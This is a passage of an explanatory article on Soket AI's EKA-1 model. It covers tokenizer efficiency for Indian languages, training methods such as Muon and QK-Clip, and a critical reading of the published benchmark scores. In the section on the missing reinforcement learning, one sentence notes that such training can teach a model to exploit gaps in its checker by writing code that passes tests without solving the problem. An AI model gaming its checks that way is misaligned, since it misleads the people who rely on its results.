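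The comparison with Qwen3 is plausible. Soket's two percentages imply that Qwen3 needs about 3.1 times as many tokens as Sarvam-105B. For Qwen2.5, the generation before Qwen3, the counts from Arimbur and colleagues give a ratio of 3.4 in Hindi and an average of about 4.3 across the ten Indian languages with the most native speakers in the 2011 census. Soket's figure is lower than both, but it may not apply to Qwen3.8, the newer model in Soket's main tests.

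The saving is also much smaller for Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians type in Latin letters. Qwen2.5 already handles Latin letters well, so Sarvam-105B needed only about 14% fewer tokens than Qwen2.5 on Hinglish social media posts. A bank whose customers write in Hinglish would probably save far less than 69% with EKA-1.

EKA-1's tokenizer is among the best for Indian languages, but its lead over Sarvam-105B is narrow, and Soket claims a lead only over the open tokenizers it tested. One of the tokenizers that Arimbur and colleagues built also needs about 5% fewer tokens than Sarvam-105B across the same ten languages. Another needs about 10% fewer because its tokens can span several words, and its vocabulary is only slightly larger than EKA-1's. An independent developer, vivekvar, reports that *indictok‑256k* has 14% better average fertility than Sarvam-105B across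 all 22 scheduled languages.

Fewer tokens make a model faster. *IndicSuperTokenizer* (2025) reports 44% higher throughput with its tokenizer than with that of Meta's Llama 4. Fewer tokens don't make a model's answers better, however, and EKA-1 ranked only fourth of eight models on both of Soket's Indian-language benchmarks.

### What a large vocabulary costs

A larger vocabulary almost always lowers fertility, so fertility alone would favour the largest one a developer could build. *Phase 1 Tokenizers*, a small Hindi and Nepali project, gives this as a reason not to rely on it alone. Each entry needs its own vector in the model. If EKA-1's vectors have 2,688 numbers, as in Nemotron 3 Nano, the table of vectors contains:

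256,000 × 2,688 ≈ 688 million parameters

The final matrix, which scores candidates for the next token, is the same size. Unless EKA-1 uses one table for both purposes, the two take up nearly 1.4 billion parameters, more than half of the roughly 2.5 billion outside the experts. The first table adds almost no computation because the model looks up only one row per token. The final matrix adds more because the model uses all of it for each token it writes.

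In experiments by Arimbur and colleagues, doubling the tokenizer's vocabulary from 65,536 entries to 131,072 cut the median token count across 204 languages by about 9%. Doubling it again to 262,144 cut the count by another 9%, but required twice as many new entries. The model also has fewer chances to learn what rare entries mean, because they seldom appear in training.

### How many languages it covers

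Soket's press release confirms that the hundred languages in some reports include programming languages, so the count of natural languages remains 39. The release, as carried in Webindia123's *IndiaAI Mission-backed startup Soket AI raises USD 27 million seed round* (2026), says the model understands "over 100 languages, including Indian, global and programming languages". AIKosh's entry for EKA-1, shown on the page for Project EKA's *EKA Pretraining Indic Corpus v1* (2025), lists "100+ languages" without mentioning programming languages.

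According to Ahmed, the 39 languages include all 22 scheduled languages. English and 16 others make up the rest. Inclusion means only that Soket collected some text in a language, which could be a vast amount for Hindi and very little for Bodo.

### The smaller scheduled languages

Soket's headline token savings leave out 12 of the 22 scheduled languages. If its ten are those with the most native speakers, the 12 are Assamese, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Meitei (also called Manipuri), Nepali, Punjabi, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi. Other tokenizers vary widely on these languages. The ratios below, from Arimbur and colleagues, compare each language with English on the same tokenizer:

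| Language | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.43 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Maithili | 4.39 | 1.76 | 1.64 |
| Sindhi (Arabic script) | 2.84 | 1.71 | 2.02 |
| Kashmiri (Arabic script) | 3.45 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Meitei (Bengali script) | 5.58 | 3.07 | 2.50 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 8.93 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Script explains much of the pattern. Maithili shares Devanagari with Hindi, so the tokenizer can reuse many of the same tokens. Santali uses a different script, Ol Chiki, and a tokenizer that wasn't designed to cover it has to fall back on bytes. The test sentences did not include Bodo, Dogri or Konkani, but all three commonly use Devanagari, so EKA-1 probably handles them more like Maithili than the way such a tokenizer handles Santali.

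The training text is harder to judge because Project EKA didn't break it down by language when it published a 458 GB collection in 2025. It described the collection as covering "all Indic languages", but on the same page it promised "additional Indic languages" in later versions, so "all" was an exaggeration. Financial Express' *IT firms eye Soket's artificial intelligence model* (March 2026) reported a promise to support all 22 scheduled languages, but that was for the planned 120-billion-parameter model.

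Makhana Mornings advised businesses to treat language coverage as a reason to test a model, not as proof that it handles every dialect or specialist term. Because Soket has released the tokenizer, an office that works in Santali can count the tokens in its own documents on a laptop within minutes, but it needs fluent readers to judge EKA-1's answers.

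## How it was trained

Soket AI collected 13 trillion tokens of text for EKA-1 from web crawls, code, mathematics, scientific writing, books and synthetic data (text written by a program, usually another language model). It filtered all of this text, using separate thresholds for each language.

The separate thresholds matter because a rule that works for English can throw away good text in other languages. One common rule discards any web page whose words average more than 10 characters, since an English page like that is probably junk. Tamil words are generally much longer (the word for "to the customers" has 20 characters), so this rule could discard an ordinary Tamil page. For a language with little text online, loose thresholds let in spam and bad machine translation, but strict ones may leave too little text to learn from.

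The main training run used 6.5 trillion tokens from this collection, or half the total. Developers usually sample some sources more heavily than others, so EKA-1 may have trained several times on some pages and never on many others.

| Stage | Length of text | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 4K tokens | 6.5 trillion tokens from the full mixture |
| Mid-training, in two stages | Extended to 64K | More long documents, whole code projects and reasoning |
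| Supervised fine-tuning, in three stages | 4K, 16K, then 64K | Example answers |
| Reinforcement learning | – | Unfinished |

### Main training

Soket began with short texts because most web pages are short and attention takes much more computation on long ones. A 64K-token text needs 256 times as many comparisons between tokens as a 4K-token text, or 16 times as many per token.

The training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction error. These results together are called the gradient, and the optimizer is the rule that uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. Soket used two optimizers, Muon for the matrices and AdamW for the other parameters.

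AdamW, the standard optimizer for years, updates each parameter separately. It divides a running average of the parameter's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

A matrix, however, acts as a whole. It stretches a vector by different factors in different directions, and these factors are called singular values. In a typical gradient matrix a few singular values are much larger than the rest, so an update that follows the gradient mostly changes the matrix in those few directions. Muon keeps the directions and pushes all the singular values towards one, as *ArchSpace* (2026) explains. A two-by-two matrix shows the difference:

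| | First row | Second row | Effect on the direction (1, 1) | Effect on the direction (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | 5.05, 4.95 | 4.95, 5.05 | × 10 | × 0.1 |
| AdamW's update, if the gradient is steady | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | × 2 | × 0 |
| Muon's update | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

(The table leaves out the overall step size and the minus sign that makes the error go down.) The four gradients are nearly equal, so AdamW moves all four parameters by the same amount, with no movement in the weaker direction. Muon gives both directions the same weight.

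The weaker direction might be noise, or it might be something the model rarely encounters but should learn. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) argues for the second possibility, reporting that Muon learns facts that are rare in the training data better than Adam does. This could also help with languages that make up a tiny part of Soket's corpus, but that is speculation.

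Calculating singular values exactly at every step would be slow. Muon instead uses an approximation called the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. After scaling the matrix so that no singular value exceeds one, the simplest version replaces each singular value s with:

1.5s − 0.5s³

A value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. A value of 0.01 reaches only about 0.08 after five rounds, so very weak directions stay weak. Practical versions use faster formulas but have the same difficulty. For this reason, *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked how small the singular values become during training, in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

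Developers then usually rescale Muon's update to about the size of a typical AdamW update. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that this lets the two optimizers share a step-size schedule.

Muon works only on matrices, so AdamW trains the parameters that are single numbers or lists of numbers. By convention, AdamW also trains the table of token vectors. This table is a matrix, but the model only looks up rows in it, so there is less reason to even out its directions. *MeqMuon* (2026) describes the same division, with AdamW also training the final matrix that scores the next token. If Soket followed this convention, AdamW trained up to about 1.4 billion of EKA-1's parameters, based on the earlier estimate of vocabulary size, and Muon trained nearly all the rest, including the experts.

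The case for Muon is good. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* cites a 2025 result that Muon is twice as computationally efficient as AdamW. Trinity Mini, a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Arcee, is also a close precedent. It has 26 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and its main training covered 10 trillion tokens, about 50% more than EKA-1's. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee trained Trinity Mini and two sister models with Muon without any loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error that can ruin a run.

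### Keeping attention scores under control

A known side effect of Muon is that attention scores can keep growing during training. If a query scores 5 against one token's key and 4 against another's, the two tokens get weights of 73% and 27%. If both scores grow tenfold, to 50 and 40, the first token gets 99.995% of the weight. A small change in the parameters can then switch almost all the attention from one token to another, which makes the gradients spike.

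QK-Clip, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced with its Kimi K2 model in 2025, limits this growth. After each update, it finds the largest score that each attention head has produced. If that score exceeds a threshold, it shrinks the head's query and key matrices. For example, if the threshold is 100 and a head's largest score is 400, the score has to fall to a quarter. Halving both matrices achieves this because the score is a product of a query and a key.

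In latent attention, all the heads share a position key, so shrinking it to correct one head would also weaken heads whose scores were fine. Kimi K2 also uses latent attention, and Moonshot's method leaves the shared key unchanged and adjusts only the parts specific to the head being corrected.

Large scores are not always harmful. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B, which is a usable model. Those scores are far above Kimi K2's threshold of 100. The largest score changed by no more than 1% during a further round of training with either Muon or AdamW, so that round did not need clipping. Runaway growth is a more serious risk in main training because it is far longer and starts from random parameters.

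Soket also used QK-LayerNorm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the layer compares them. This limits the attention scores too, so QK-Clip may have been a backup that was rarely needed.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Soket also used multi-token prediction, in which a small additional part of the model predicts one or more tokens beyond the next one. The errors in these predictions are added to the error in the ordinary next-token prediction, and the model is trained to reduce the total. Given "The annual interest", for example, the ordinary target is "rate" and the additional target might be "is". To get both right, the vector for "interest" has to contain information about more than the next word, so the model learns more from the same text. In 2024, researchers at Meta found that this method improved larger models' code but made their smallest models slightly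 worse.

The additional predictions can also speed up a finished model. The small part predicts one token ahead, and the main model checks that prediction while calculating the token after it. If 80% of the predictions are right, the model produces an average of 1.8 tokens per pass instead of one. The main model can reject any prediction, so the speedup need not change the quality of the answer.

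### Extending the context to 64K

During main training, EKA-1 processed texts of up to 4K tokens. Soket then extended this limit to 64K in two mid-training stages, which used more long documents, reasoning data and repository-level code. Repository-level code contains whole software projects, so a model can learn connections that it can't learn from 4K extracts, such as when one file uses a function that another file defines thousands of tokens earlier.

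Only the six attention layers needed adapting, because only they encode position explicitly. Their rotary embeddings rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key, each pair at its own speed. With the original rotary settings and 32 pairs, which may differ from EKA-1's setup, the fastest pair completes a circle in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 47,000. The slowest pair turns only 31 degrees over a 4K-token text but 501 degrees over a 64K-token text, and main training did not prepare the model for most of those angles.

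Slowing every pair 16-fold would bring the slowest back to 31 degrees. But it would also cut the fastest pair's turn between one token and the next from 57 degrees to less than 4, making neighbouring words hard to tell apart. YaRN, a 2023 method that Soket used during fine-tuning, keeps the fast pairs unchanged, slows the slow ones by the full factor and slows those in between by less.

The Mamba-2 layers need no new settings, but they still benefit from training on long texts. Keeping information for 60,000 tokens doesn't reduce the loss on a 4K-token text, so training on texts of that length doesn't push the layers toward a decay slow enough to do it.

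### Fine-tuning

After mid-training, a model continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Soket trained EKA-1 on example answers, first at a length of 4K tokens, then 16K, then 64K. Short examples take less compute and teach the basic form of an answer. Long ones can include an extended chain of reasoning or a series of tool calls with their results.

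Soket reports that the loss curves, which track prediction error, stayed smooth throughout, and concludes that the longer texts did not destabilise training. That conclusion is fair, but a smooth curve is weak evidence that the model uses all 64K tokens well. Most tokens are predictable from the few hundred before them, so the average error can be low even if the model can't find a clause 50,000 tokens back.

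### The missing reinforcement learning

The released version of EKA-1 has only been fine-tuned. Soket says the model's reinforcement learning is unfinished, whereas most of the models it compared with EKA-1 have had that training. It also notes that EKA-1 trails in mathematics and instruction-following.

In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers someone else has written, whereas in RL it learns from its own attempts. Suppose it tries a math problem eight times and a checking program marks three attempts correct, for an average score of 0.375. In a common form of RL, each correct attempt gets a rating of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The software then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

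The checker can run tests on code, and it can count words or check a format to see whether the model followed instructions. For agentic use, it can check whether the model finished the whole task, which matters because one bad tool call can spoil every later step. Fine-tuning examples mostly show work that goes well, so a model trained only on them gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

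Microsoft AI (2026) reports "long, log-linear performance improvement" from RL on its MAI-Thinking-1 model, meaning that the gains continued for a long time, with each doubling of effort adding roughly the same amount. But that model has 35 billion active parameters, nearly ten times as many as EKA-1, and RL only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they are all rated zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL can also teach a model to exploit gaps in the checker, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

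NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is a closer guide to what Soket has left to do. It describes a far larger model that also combines Mamba layers, latent experts and multi-token prediction. After fine-tuning the model, NVIDIA used RL in several environments. It also trained the model on its own outputs, with guidance from several teacher models.

### 6.5 or 7.5 trillion tokens?

At the November launch, webindia123 reported that Soket had trained EKA-1 on 7.5 trillion tokens, and Makhana Mornings repeated the figure the next day. Neither outlet broke it down. Soket's report gives 6.5 trillion tokens for main training.

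Mid-training is the most likely explanation for the difference, because the launch figure covered all of training and the 6.5 trillion tokens did not include the two mid-training stages. Fine-tuning probably added little, since sets of example answers are usually far smaller than a trillion tokens. Mid-training would have had to use about a trillion tokens to explain the difference, but Soket's introduction describes the material in those stages without giving its size. The launch figure could also have been a plan or a mistake.

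The right figure for comparing EKA-1's main training with that of other models is 6.5 trillion tokens. The comparison is still inexact, because a trillion EKA-1 tokens in the main Indian languages contain about three times as much text as a trillion Qwen3 tokens.

### How much computing it took

Soket's final run used about 794,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 896 NVIDIA H100 chips, with access to subsidised national computing, as IANS reported. If all the chips ran without a break, that comes to:

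794,000 ÷ 896 ≈ 886 hours, or about 37 days

A standard rule gives a rough estimate of the calculations involved:

6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 3.6 billion × 6.5 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations

The factor of 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition per active parameter when the model makes a prediction, plus about twice as many operations to compute the gradient. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, the updates to the Mamba-2 state and the optimizer's work, as well as mid-training, fine-tuning and any trial runs. With 7.5 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²³ operations.

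Dividing the estimate by the GPU-hours gives about 49 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H100 can in theory perform about 990 trillion at the 16-bit precision common in training, so Soket got roughly 5% of the maximum, which is low. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, using figures DeepSeek published in 2024, gives about 340 trillion on similar chips, although DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

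Part of the gap may come from work that the estimate omits. EKA-1's design probably also contributes, because small experts give each chip small matrices to multiply, and the cluster may spend much of its time moving tokens between chips. Using 7.5 trillion tokens raises the rate only to about 57 trillion, so we can't tell from the GPU-hours which token figure is right.

The operation count is also a poor guide to quality. Magic, an American company working on coding models, uses the same rule in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting unfamiliar text with about half the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. That amount is close to the estimate for EKA-1 and about a fiftieth of what Magic estimates DeepSeek used.

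## What the published tests show

Soket AI compared EKA-1 with seven open-weight models on eleven tests, all of which it ran itself. EKA-1 came first on two tests, last on two, and below the middle of the group on most of the rest. Both first places were on coding tests and depend on several other models' scores, which are almost certainly too low.

### What the tests measure

MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a widely used set of four-option exam questions on subjects from law to physics. In BoolQ, the model reads a short passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. About 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a program that always answered yes would score about 62%.

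Two tests use Indian languages. MILU consists of multiple-choice questions from Indian exams. In XQuAD-IN, the model reads a passage that contains the answer to a question, so the test measures reading comprehension more than knowledge.

IFEval contains requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. Soket reports the strictest version of the score, in which one broken condition fails the whole request.

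GSM8K has school-level word problems, and the grading software compares only the final number. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. Its grading software usually looks for the answer inside a "boxed" command, so a model can solve a problem and still be graded wrong if it doesn't box the answer.

The other four tests are for Python code. In HumanEval, the model gets the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and has to write the rest. The answer counts only if the code passes every test when run. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that HumanEval has 164 problems with about 8 tests each, and that HumanEval+ adds an average of 754 tests per problem to catch code that works only in simple cases.

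MBPP has short tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve, according to *daVinci-LLM* (2026). Each task comes with three tests, and MBPP+ adds about 104 more. *PaT* (2026) notes that the original MBPP prompts include the tests used for grading, so the expected results are available to a model before it writes any code.

### The scores

The table gives the scores Soket AI published, as percentages, with the rivals in alphabetical order. The last column gives EKA-1's rank among the eight models.

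| Test | EKA-1 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-20B | Muse-Glimmer | Nemotron-3-Nano | Qwen3.8-27B | Sarvam-30B | EKA-1's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 80.5 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 91.9 | 69.9 | 5 |
| BoolQ | 82.7 | 81.0 | 88.1 | 75.4 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 6 |
| MILU | 49.9 | 69.6 | 48.5 | 49.3 | 72.6 | 45.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 4 |
| XQuAD-IN | 86.0 | 89.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 | 64.2 | 80.2 | 62.6 | 4 |
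| IFEval | 72.6 | 94.5 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 8 |
| HumanEval | 95.1 | 34.8 | 41.5 | 90.9 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 1 |
| HumanEval+ | 89.6 | 33.5 | 40.9 | 86.0 | 60.4 | 71.3 | 82.9 | 78.0 | 1 |
| MBPP | 89.9 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 95.2 | 92.6 | 6 |
| MBPP+ | 75.1 | 82.8 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 95.0 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 94.2 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 7 |
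| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 90.6 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 7 |

The ranks make some small differences look large. Soket's MBPP+ percentages all match whole numbers of the test's 378 tasks, with EKA-1 solving 284 and Nemotron-3-Nano 285, so EKA-1 is last by one task. On GSM8K, it is about three points behind the leader. IFEval is a clearer weakness, because five of the seven rivals are more than ten points ahead, four of them by about twenty.

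The two first places are also weaker evidence than they seem, because HumanEval and HumanEval+ use the same 164 problems. A model that does well on HumanEval will usually do well on HumanEval+.

### The coding lead

EKA-1 solved 156 HumanEval problems, and GPT-OSS-20B, in second place, solved 149. The gap could be partly luck, because models often choose their tokens with some randomness and can pass a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) ran all of HumanEval repeatedly on two other models and found standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.0 percentage points. If EKA-1 and GPT-OSS-20B vary about as much, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 to 2.9 points. In that case, EKA-1's lead of about 4 points is probably real, but it could shrink a lot in a repeat.

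The lowest HumanEval scores are a bigger problem. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a Google model, is last on HumanEval with 34.8 but first on MBPP with 95.5. Both tests require writing short Python functions, so it is hard to see how a model could solve nearly all of one set and fail about two thirds of the other.

Other published results suggest that the 34.8 understates Gemma's ability. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't list HumanEval among its main results, but reports a score of 77.1 on LiveCodeBench, which uses much harder problems from programming competitions. For *What did gemma see?*, the developer Kilner tested a compressed copy of the same Gemma model on all 164 HumanEval problems. It solved 97.6% at the first attempt without a separate reasoning step, and 100% with one. In *Gemma-4-26B-A4B FP8*, a small user test published on Hugging Face, the model solved 29 of 30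 HumanEval problems.

Kilner ran the test informally and alone on a home set-up, so 97.6 should not simply replace 34.8 in the table. But compression normally makes a model slightly worse, so it can't explain a result 63 points higher. If Gemma really scores in the high nineties, EKA-1 is probably not first on HumanEval.

Soket's own numbers also look more like a grading fault than bad code. Of the 57 problems that Gemma passed on HumanEval, it still passed 55 when HumanEval+ added hundreds of tests to each. GLM-4.7-Flash, whose score of 41.5 is similarly odd, went from 68 problems passed to 67. A model that is weak at coding usually writes some code that passes a few simple tests but fails on unusual inputs, so bad code would more likely have led to a steeper drop. This isn't conclusive, because the problems the two models passed may have been the easiest ones.

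One likely cause is how the grading software assembles the program. HumanEval gives the model the start of a function, and some grading software joins the model's answer to that start and runs the result. This works if the model writes only the remaining lines. If it writes a polite sentence and then the whole function again, the program may crash even though the function is correct. MBPP describes the task in words and provides no half-written function, so such answers would cause fewer failures there.

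Gemma's chat template, the rules that turn a conversation into the text the model receives, also has a known fault. When a user turns reasoning off, the template normally adds an empty reasoning section so that the model goes straight to its answer. *Fix missing thinking channel in Gemma 4 chat template when using continue_final_message* reports that the template omits this section when the software has already written the beginning of the answer, as software for testing code often does. The model might then start reasoning in the middle of a program. This fault can't fully explain the low scores, though, because GLM-4.7-Flash has its own template and also scored badly, and the fault would have to affect HumanEval but not MBPP.

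Test set-up can change scores by this much in other subjects too. In the Hugging Face test, Gemma solved only 13 of 30 competition maths problems, or 43%, partly because 10 of its answers hit a length limit. Soket measured 98.2 for the same model on MATH-500, though the problems differ somewhat. The lower figure doesn't show that Gemma is bad at maths, and its HumanEval score in Soket's table deserves the same caution.

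EKA-1's own coding scores look believable. The best comparison is a model from Gnani.ai, another Indian company, with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (Raj, Maan and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's scores after supervised fine-tuning and again after RL. After fine-tuning alone, the stage EKA-1 has reached, it scored 88.7 on HumanEval+ and 75.2 on MBPP+. EKA-1 scored 89.6 and 75.1. A very good HumanEval+ score with a middling MBPP+ score therefore seems ordinary for a fine-tuned model of this size. The unusual results in Soket's table are some rivals' very low HumanEval scores.

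### An old test

OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021, and its problems and many solutions to them have been on the public web since then. They may be in the training data of any model trained on web pages and code. This overlap, known as contamination, lets a model score well by reproducing memorized answers. Developers usually try to remove test problems from their training data, but rewritten copies are hard to find, especially in text generated by other models.

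There is no direct evidence of contamination in EKA-1. Its uneven code results would be consistent with it, but MBPP is equally old, and the Gnani.ai model has almost the same pattern. That similarity doesn't rule out contamination, because both companies could have used some of the same public training examples.

Since the weights are public, outsiders can look for signs of memorised answers. HumanEval problem 145 asks for a function that sorts integers by the sum of their digits. The tests count the first digit of a negative number as negative, so −11 gives −1 + 1 = 0, but the description omits this rule. Kilner had not seen a pass in about 50 runs with other models. Gemma worked out the rule from the example in the prompt after 782 lines of reasoning. If EKA-1 wrote the right function immediately, memory would be a better explanation than skill.

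Even a clean result would be weak evidence of skill at difficult programming. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes HumanEval and MBPP as "considered relatively easy by 2025 standards". Most good models now solve nearly all the problems in both, so their scores differ little. LiveCodeBench would separate the models better, but it is not among Soket's eleven headline tests.

### Indian languages

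EKA-1 ranks fourth on both MILU and XQuAD-IN. Soket built it for Indian languages, so one would most hope for it to lead on these two tests.

*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) contains about 79,600 questions from more than 1,500 Indian exams, in ten Indian languages and English. Many require local knowledge, such as what a state government decided on a certain date or which radio waves a toll gate uses. About a quarter are translations from English. No question has more than four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

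EKA-1's 49.9 is therefore less impressive than it looks. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is roughly:

(score − 25) ÷ 75

EKA-1 scores 33%, Sarvam-30B 31% and Muse-Glimmer, the leader, 63%. If Soket used the full set of questions, the set is large enough that EKA-1's 1.6-point lead over Sarvam-30B is unlikely to be due to chance, but few users would notice the difference.

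The MILU scores may also be low for every model in the table. Qwen3.8-27B has the highest MMLU-Redux score, 91.9, but scores 57.4 on MILU, about the same as GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that Verma and colleagues tested in 2024. Raj and colleagues measured 73.2 for the Gnani.ai model before RL, far above the 49.9 that Soket measured for EKA-1. Part of the difference could be real, since Gnani.ai devoted 36% of its fine-tuning examples to Indian languages.

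The test method could also be part of the explanation. For open models, Verma and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each option, so the model couldn't reason before it chose. This suits a raw text predictor, but it can lower the score of a model trained to reason first. If Soket used this method, both the scores and the ranking could change in a test that lets the models reason.

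XQuAD-IN is harder to interpret because another language model did the grading. The test has 1,190 questions with professional translations into twelve Indian languages. Researchers normally compare the model's words with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "15 years" and the model writes "It runs for 15 years". An exact-match grader gives this zero. The usual partial score, called F1, combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference (2 of 5) with the share of the reference that the model included (2 of 2):

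F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 1 ÷ (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57

A model acting as judge would mark the answer correct. That is fairer in this case, but it means EKA-1's 86.0 cannot be compared with older results. *IndicGenBench* (2024), which introduced XQuAD-IN, reported an average of 55.7 for GPT-4, but the 30-point gap does not show that EKA-1 reads Indian languages that much better.

The judge may also ignore the language of the answer. After RL, the Gnani.ai model gave 91.7% of its XQuAD-IN answers in English, up from 8.7%, and its F1 score fell from 36.5 to 17.2. A judge that scores only the meaning could mark many of those English answers correct. Someone who asks a question in Tamil presumably wants a reply in Tamil, so Soket should report how often each model answered in the language of the question.

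Sarvam-30B is the most natural comparison, as another Indian model trained with computing from the IndiaAI Mission. Sarvam designed it for fast live use and already runs its conversation platform, Samvaad, on it. EKA-1 scores higher on five of the eleven tests, including both Indian-language ones. Its 23-point lead on XQuAD-IN is probably too large for a different judge to reverse, unless Sarvam-30B's answers had a formatting problem like Gemma's. Sarvam-30B leads on the other six tests, each by less than five points.

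MILU covers ten of India's 22 scheduled languages, and XQuAD-IN covers the same ten plus Assamese and Urdu. Soket's headline results therefore provide no evidence about the remaining ten: Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Meitei, Nepali, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi.

### Does the missing reinforcement learning explain the gaps?

Soket links EKA-1's low scores on IFEval and maths to the reinforcement learning that most competing models have had. This is a reasonable explanation for IFEval, because training can use automatic checks like IFEval's as rewards.

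In the Gnani.ai experiment, Raj and colleagues tested the same model before and after RL. Its IFEval score rose by 16.5 points, which gives an idea of the size of the effect. The same gain would lift EKA-1 from 72.6 to about 89, and from eighth place to fifth. But RL doesn't guarantee a high score. OpenAI used it to train GPT-OSS-20B, which is only seven points ahead of EKA-1.

The evidence for maths is less clear. The Gnani.ai model went from 48.8 to 84.0 on MATH-500 after RL, but much of that improvement may come from how it presented its answers. On the full set of 5,000 problems that MATH-500 is drawn from, its boxed answers were right 91–93% of the time both before and after RL. The main change was how often the grading software found a boxed answer. EKA-1 already scores 92.2 on MATH-500, so missing boxed answers can't be lowering its score much. It would need to solve about 30 more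 of the 500 problems to match Gemma, and those are likely to be hard ones.

On MBPP+, the Gnani.ai model gained 3.5 points. The same gain would move EKA-1 from last to fourth because the models' scores are close together. The Gnani.ai model's HumanEval+ score hardly changed (−0.1), so it is not especially surprising that EKA-1 can do well there without RL. On MILU, a gain of 5.2 points, like Gnani.ai's, would take EKA-1 to 55.1, still behind Qwen3.8-27B and well short of the two leaders.

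These estimates are rough because they use results from one training run on a different model. They suggest that RL could close much of the gap in following instructions, but not the gap in Indian exam knowledge. Nemotron-3-Nano may also have done better on MMLU-Redux because NVIDIA trained it on 25 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as EKA-1's main training used.

RL may also make EKA-1 worse at some things, as happened with Gnani.ai's model, whose XQuAD-IN score dropped. Raj and colleagues tried a second RL run from the same starting point, with Indian-language tasks and a reward for answering in the right script. The resulting model had an exact-match accuracy of 32.0 on XQuAD-IN, up from 12.9 in the first run, but it scored 13 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test. They changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which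 change caused the losses. Soket will face the same choice between rewarding Indian-language answers and rewarding code and reasoning.

### The results that are still missing

No outside test of EKA-1 seems to have appeared in the first days after its release. Evertiq's report of 3 December, for example, covers the launch and the funding but gives no independent scores. Some checks would be quick, since Kilner's full HumanEval run on Gemma took less than ten minutes, including retries. Anyone with a suitable machine could run EKA-1 and Gemma through the same software and settle most of the doubt about the coding lead.

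Soket has not yet published its agentic and safety results, which are due after reinforcement learning. Scores on short programs are a poor substitute for agentic tests. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scores 77.1 on LiveCodeBench, but Google DeepMind reports 14.0 for it on Terminal Bench Hard, where a model completes tasks on the command line. In simulated customer service, the same model scores 85.5 on tasks for a shop and 43.0 on tasks for a telecoms company.

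Agentic ability can also change a great deal during RL. Gnani.ai started two RL runs from the same fine-tuned model. On a telecoms customer-service test, the model from the first run scored 9.4 and the model from the second scored 36.3. The first did better on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, scoring 22.8 against 12.2. The second run also taught the model to make one tool call at a time. On a test that required several calls at once, its score fell from 69.5 after fine-tuning to 0.5, although it nearly always made the missing call if it got another turn.

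Soket has published no safety results for EKA-1, though it may have done some testing privately. It is therefore unclear how often the model helps with dangerous requests or produces abusive text, and whether it behaves equally well in Hindi and English. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 for several kinds of harmful output before releasing it.

Soket's promised results will probably describe the model after RL, not the version available for download since 1 December. Safety scores for one version may not hold for the other. Raj and colleagues tested the Gnani.ai model on questions that leave out the facts needed to answer, which can lead a model to rely on stereotypes. Its accuracy fell from 92.3 to 88.7 after RL. Soket would have to test the December weights separately to describe the version already in use.

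## Running it fast, on small hardware and without a network

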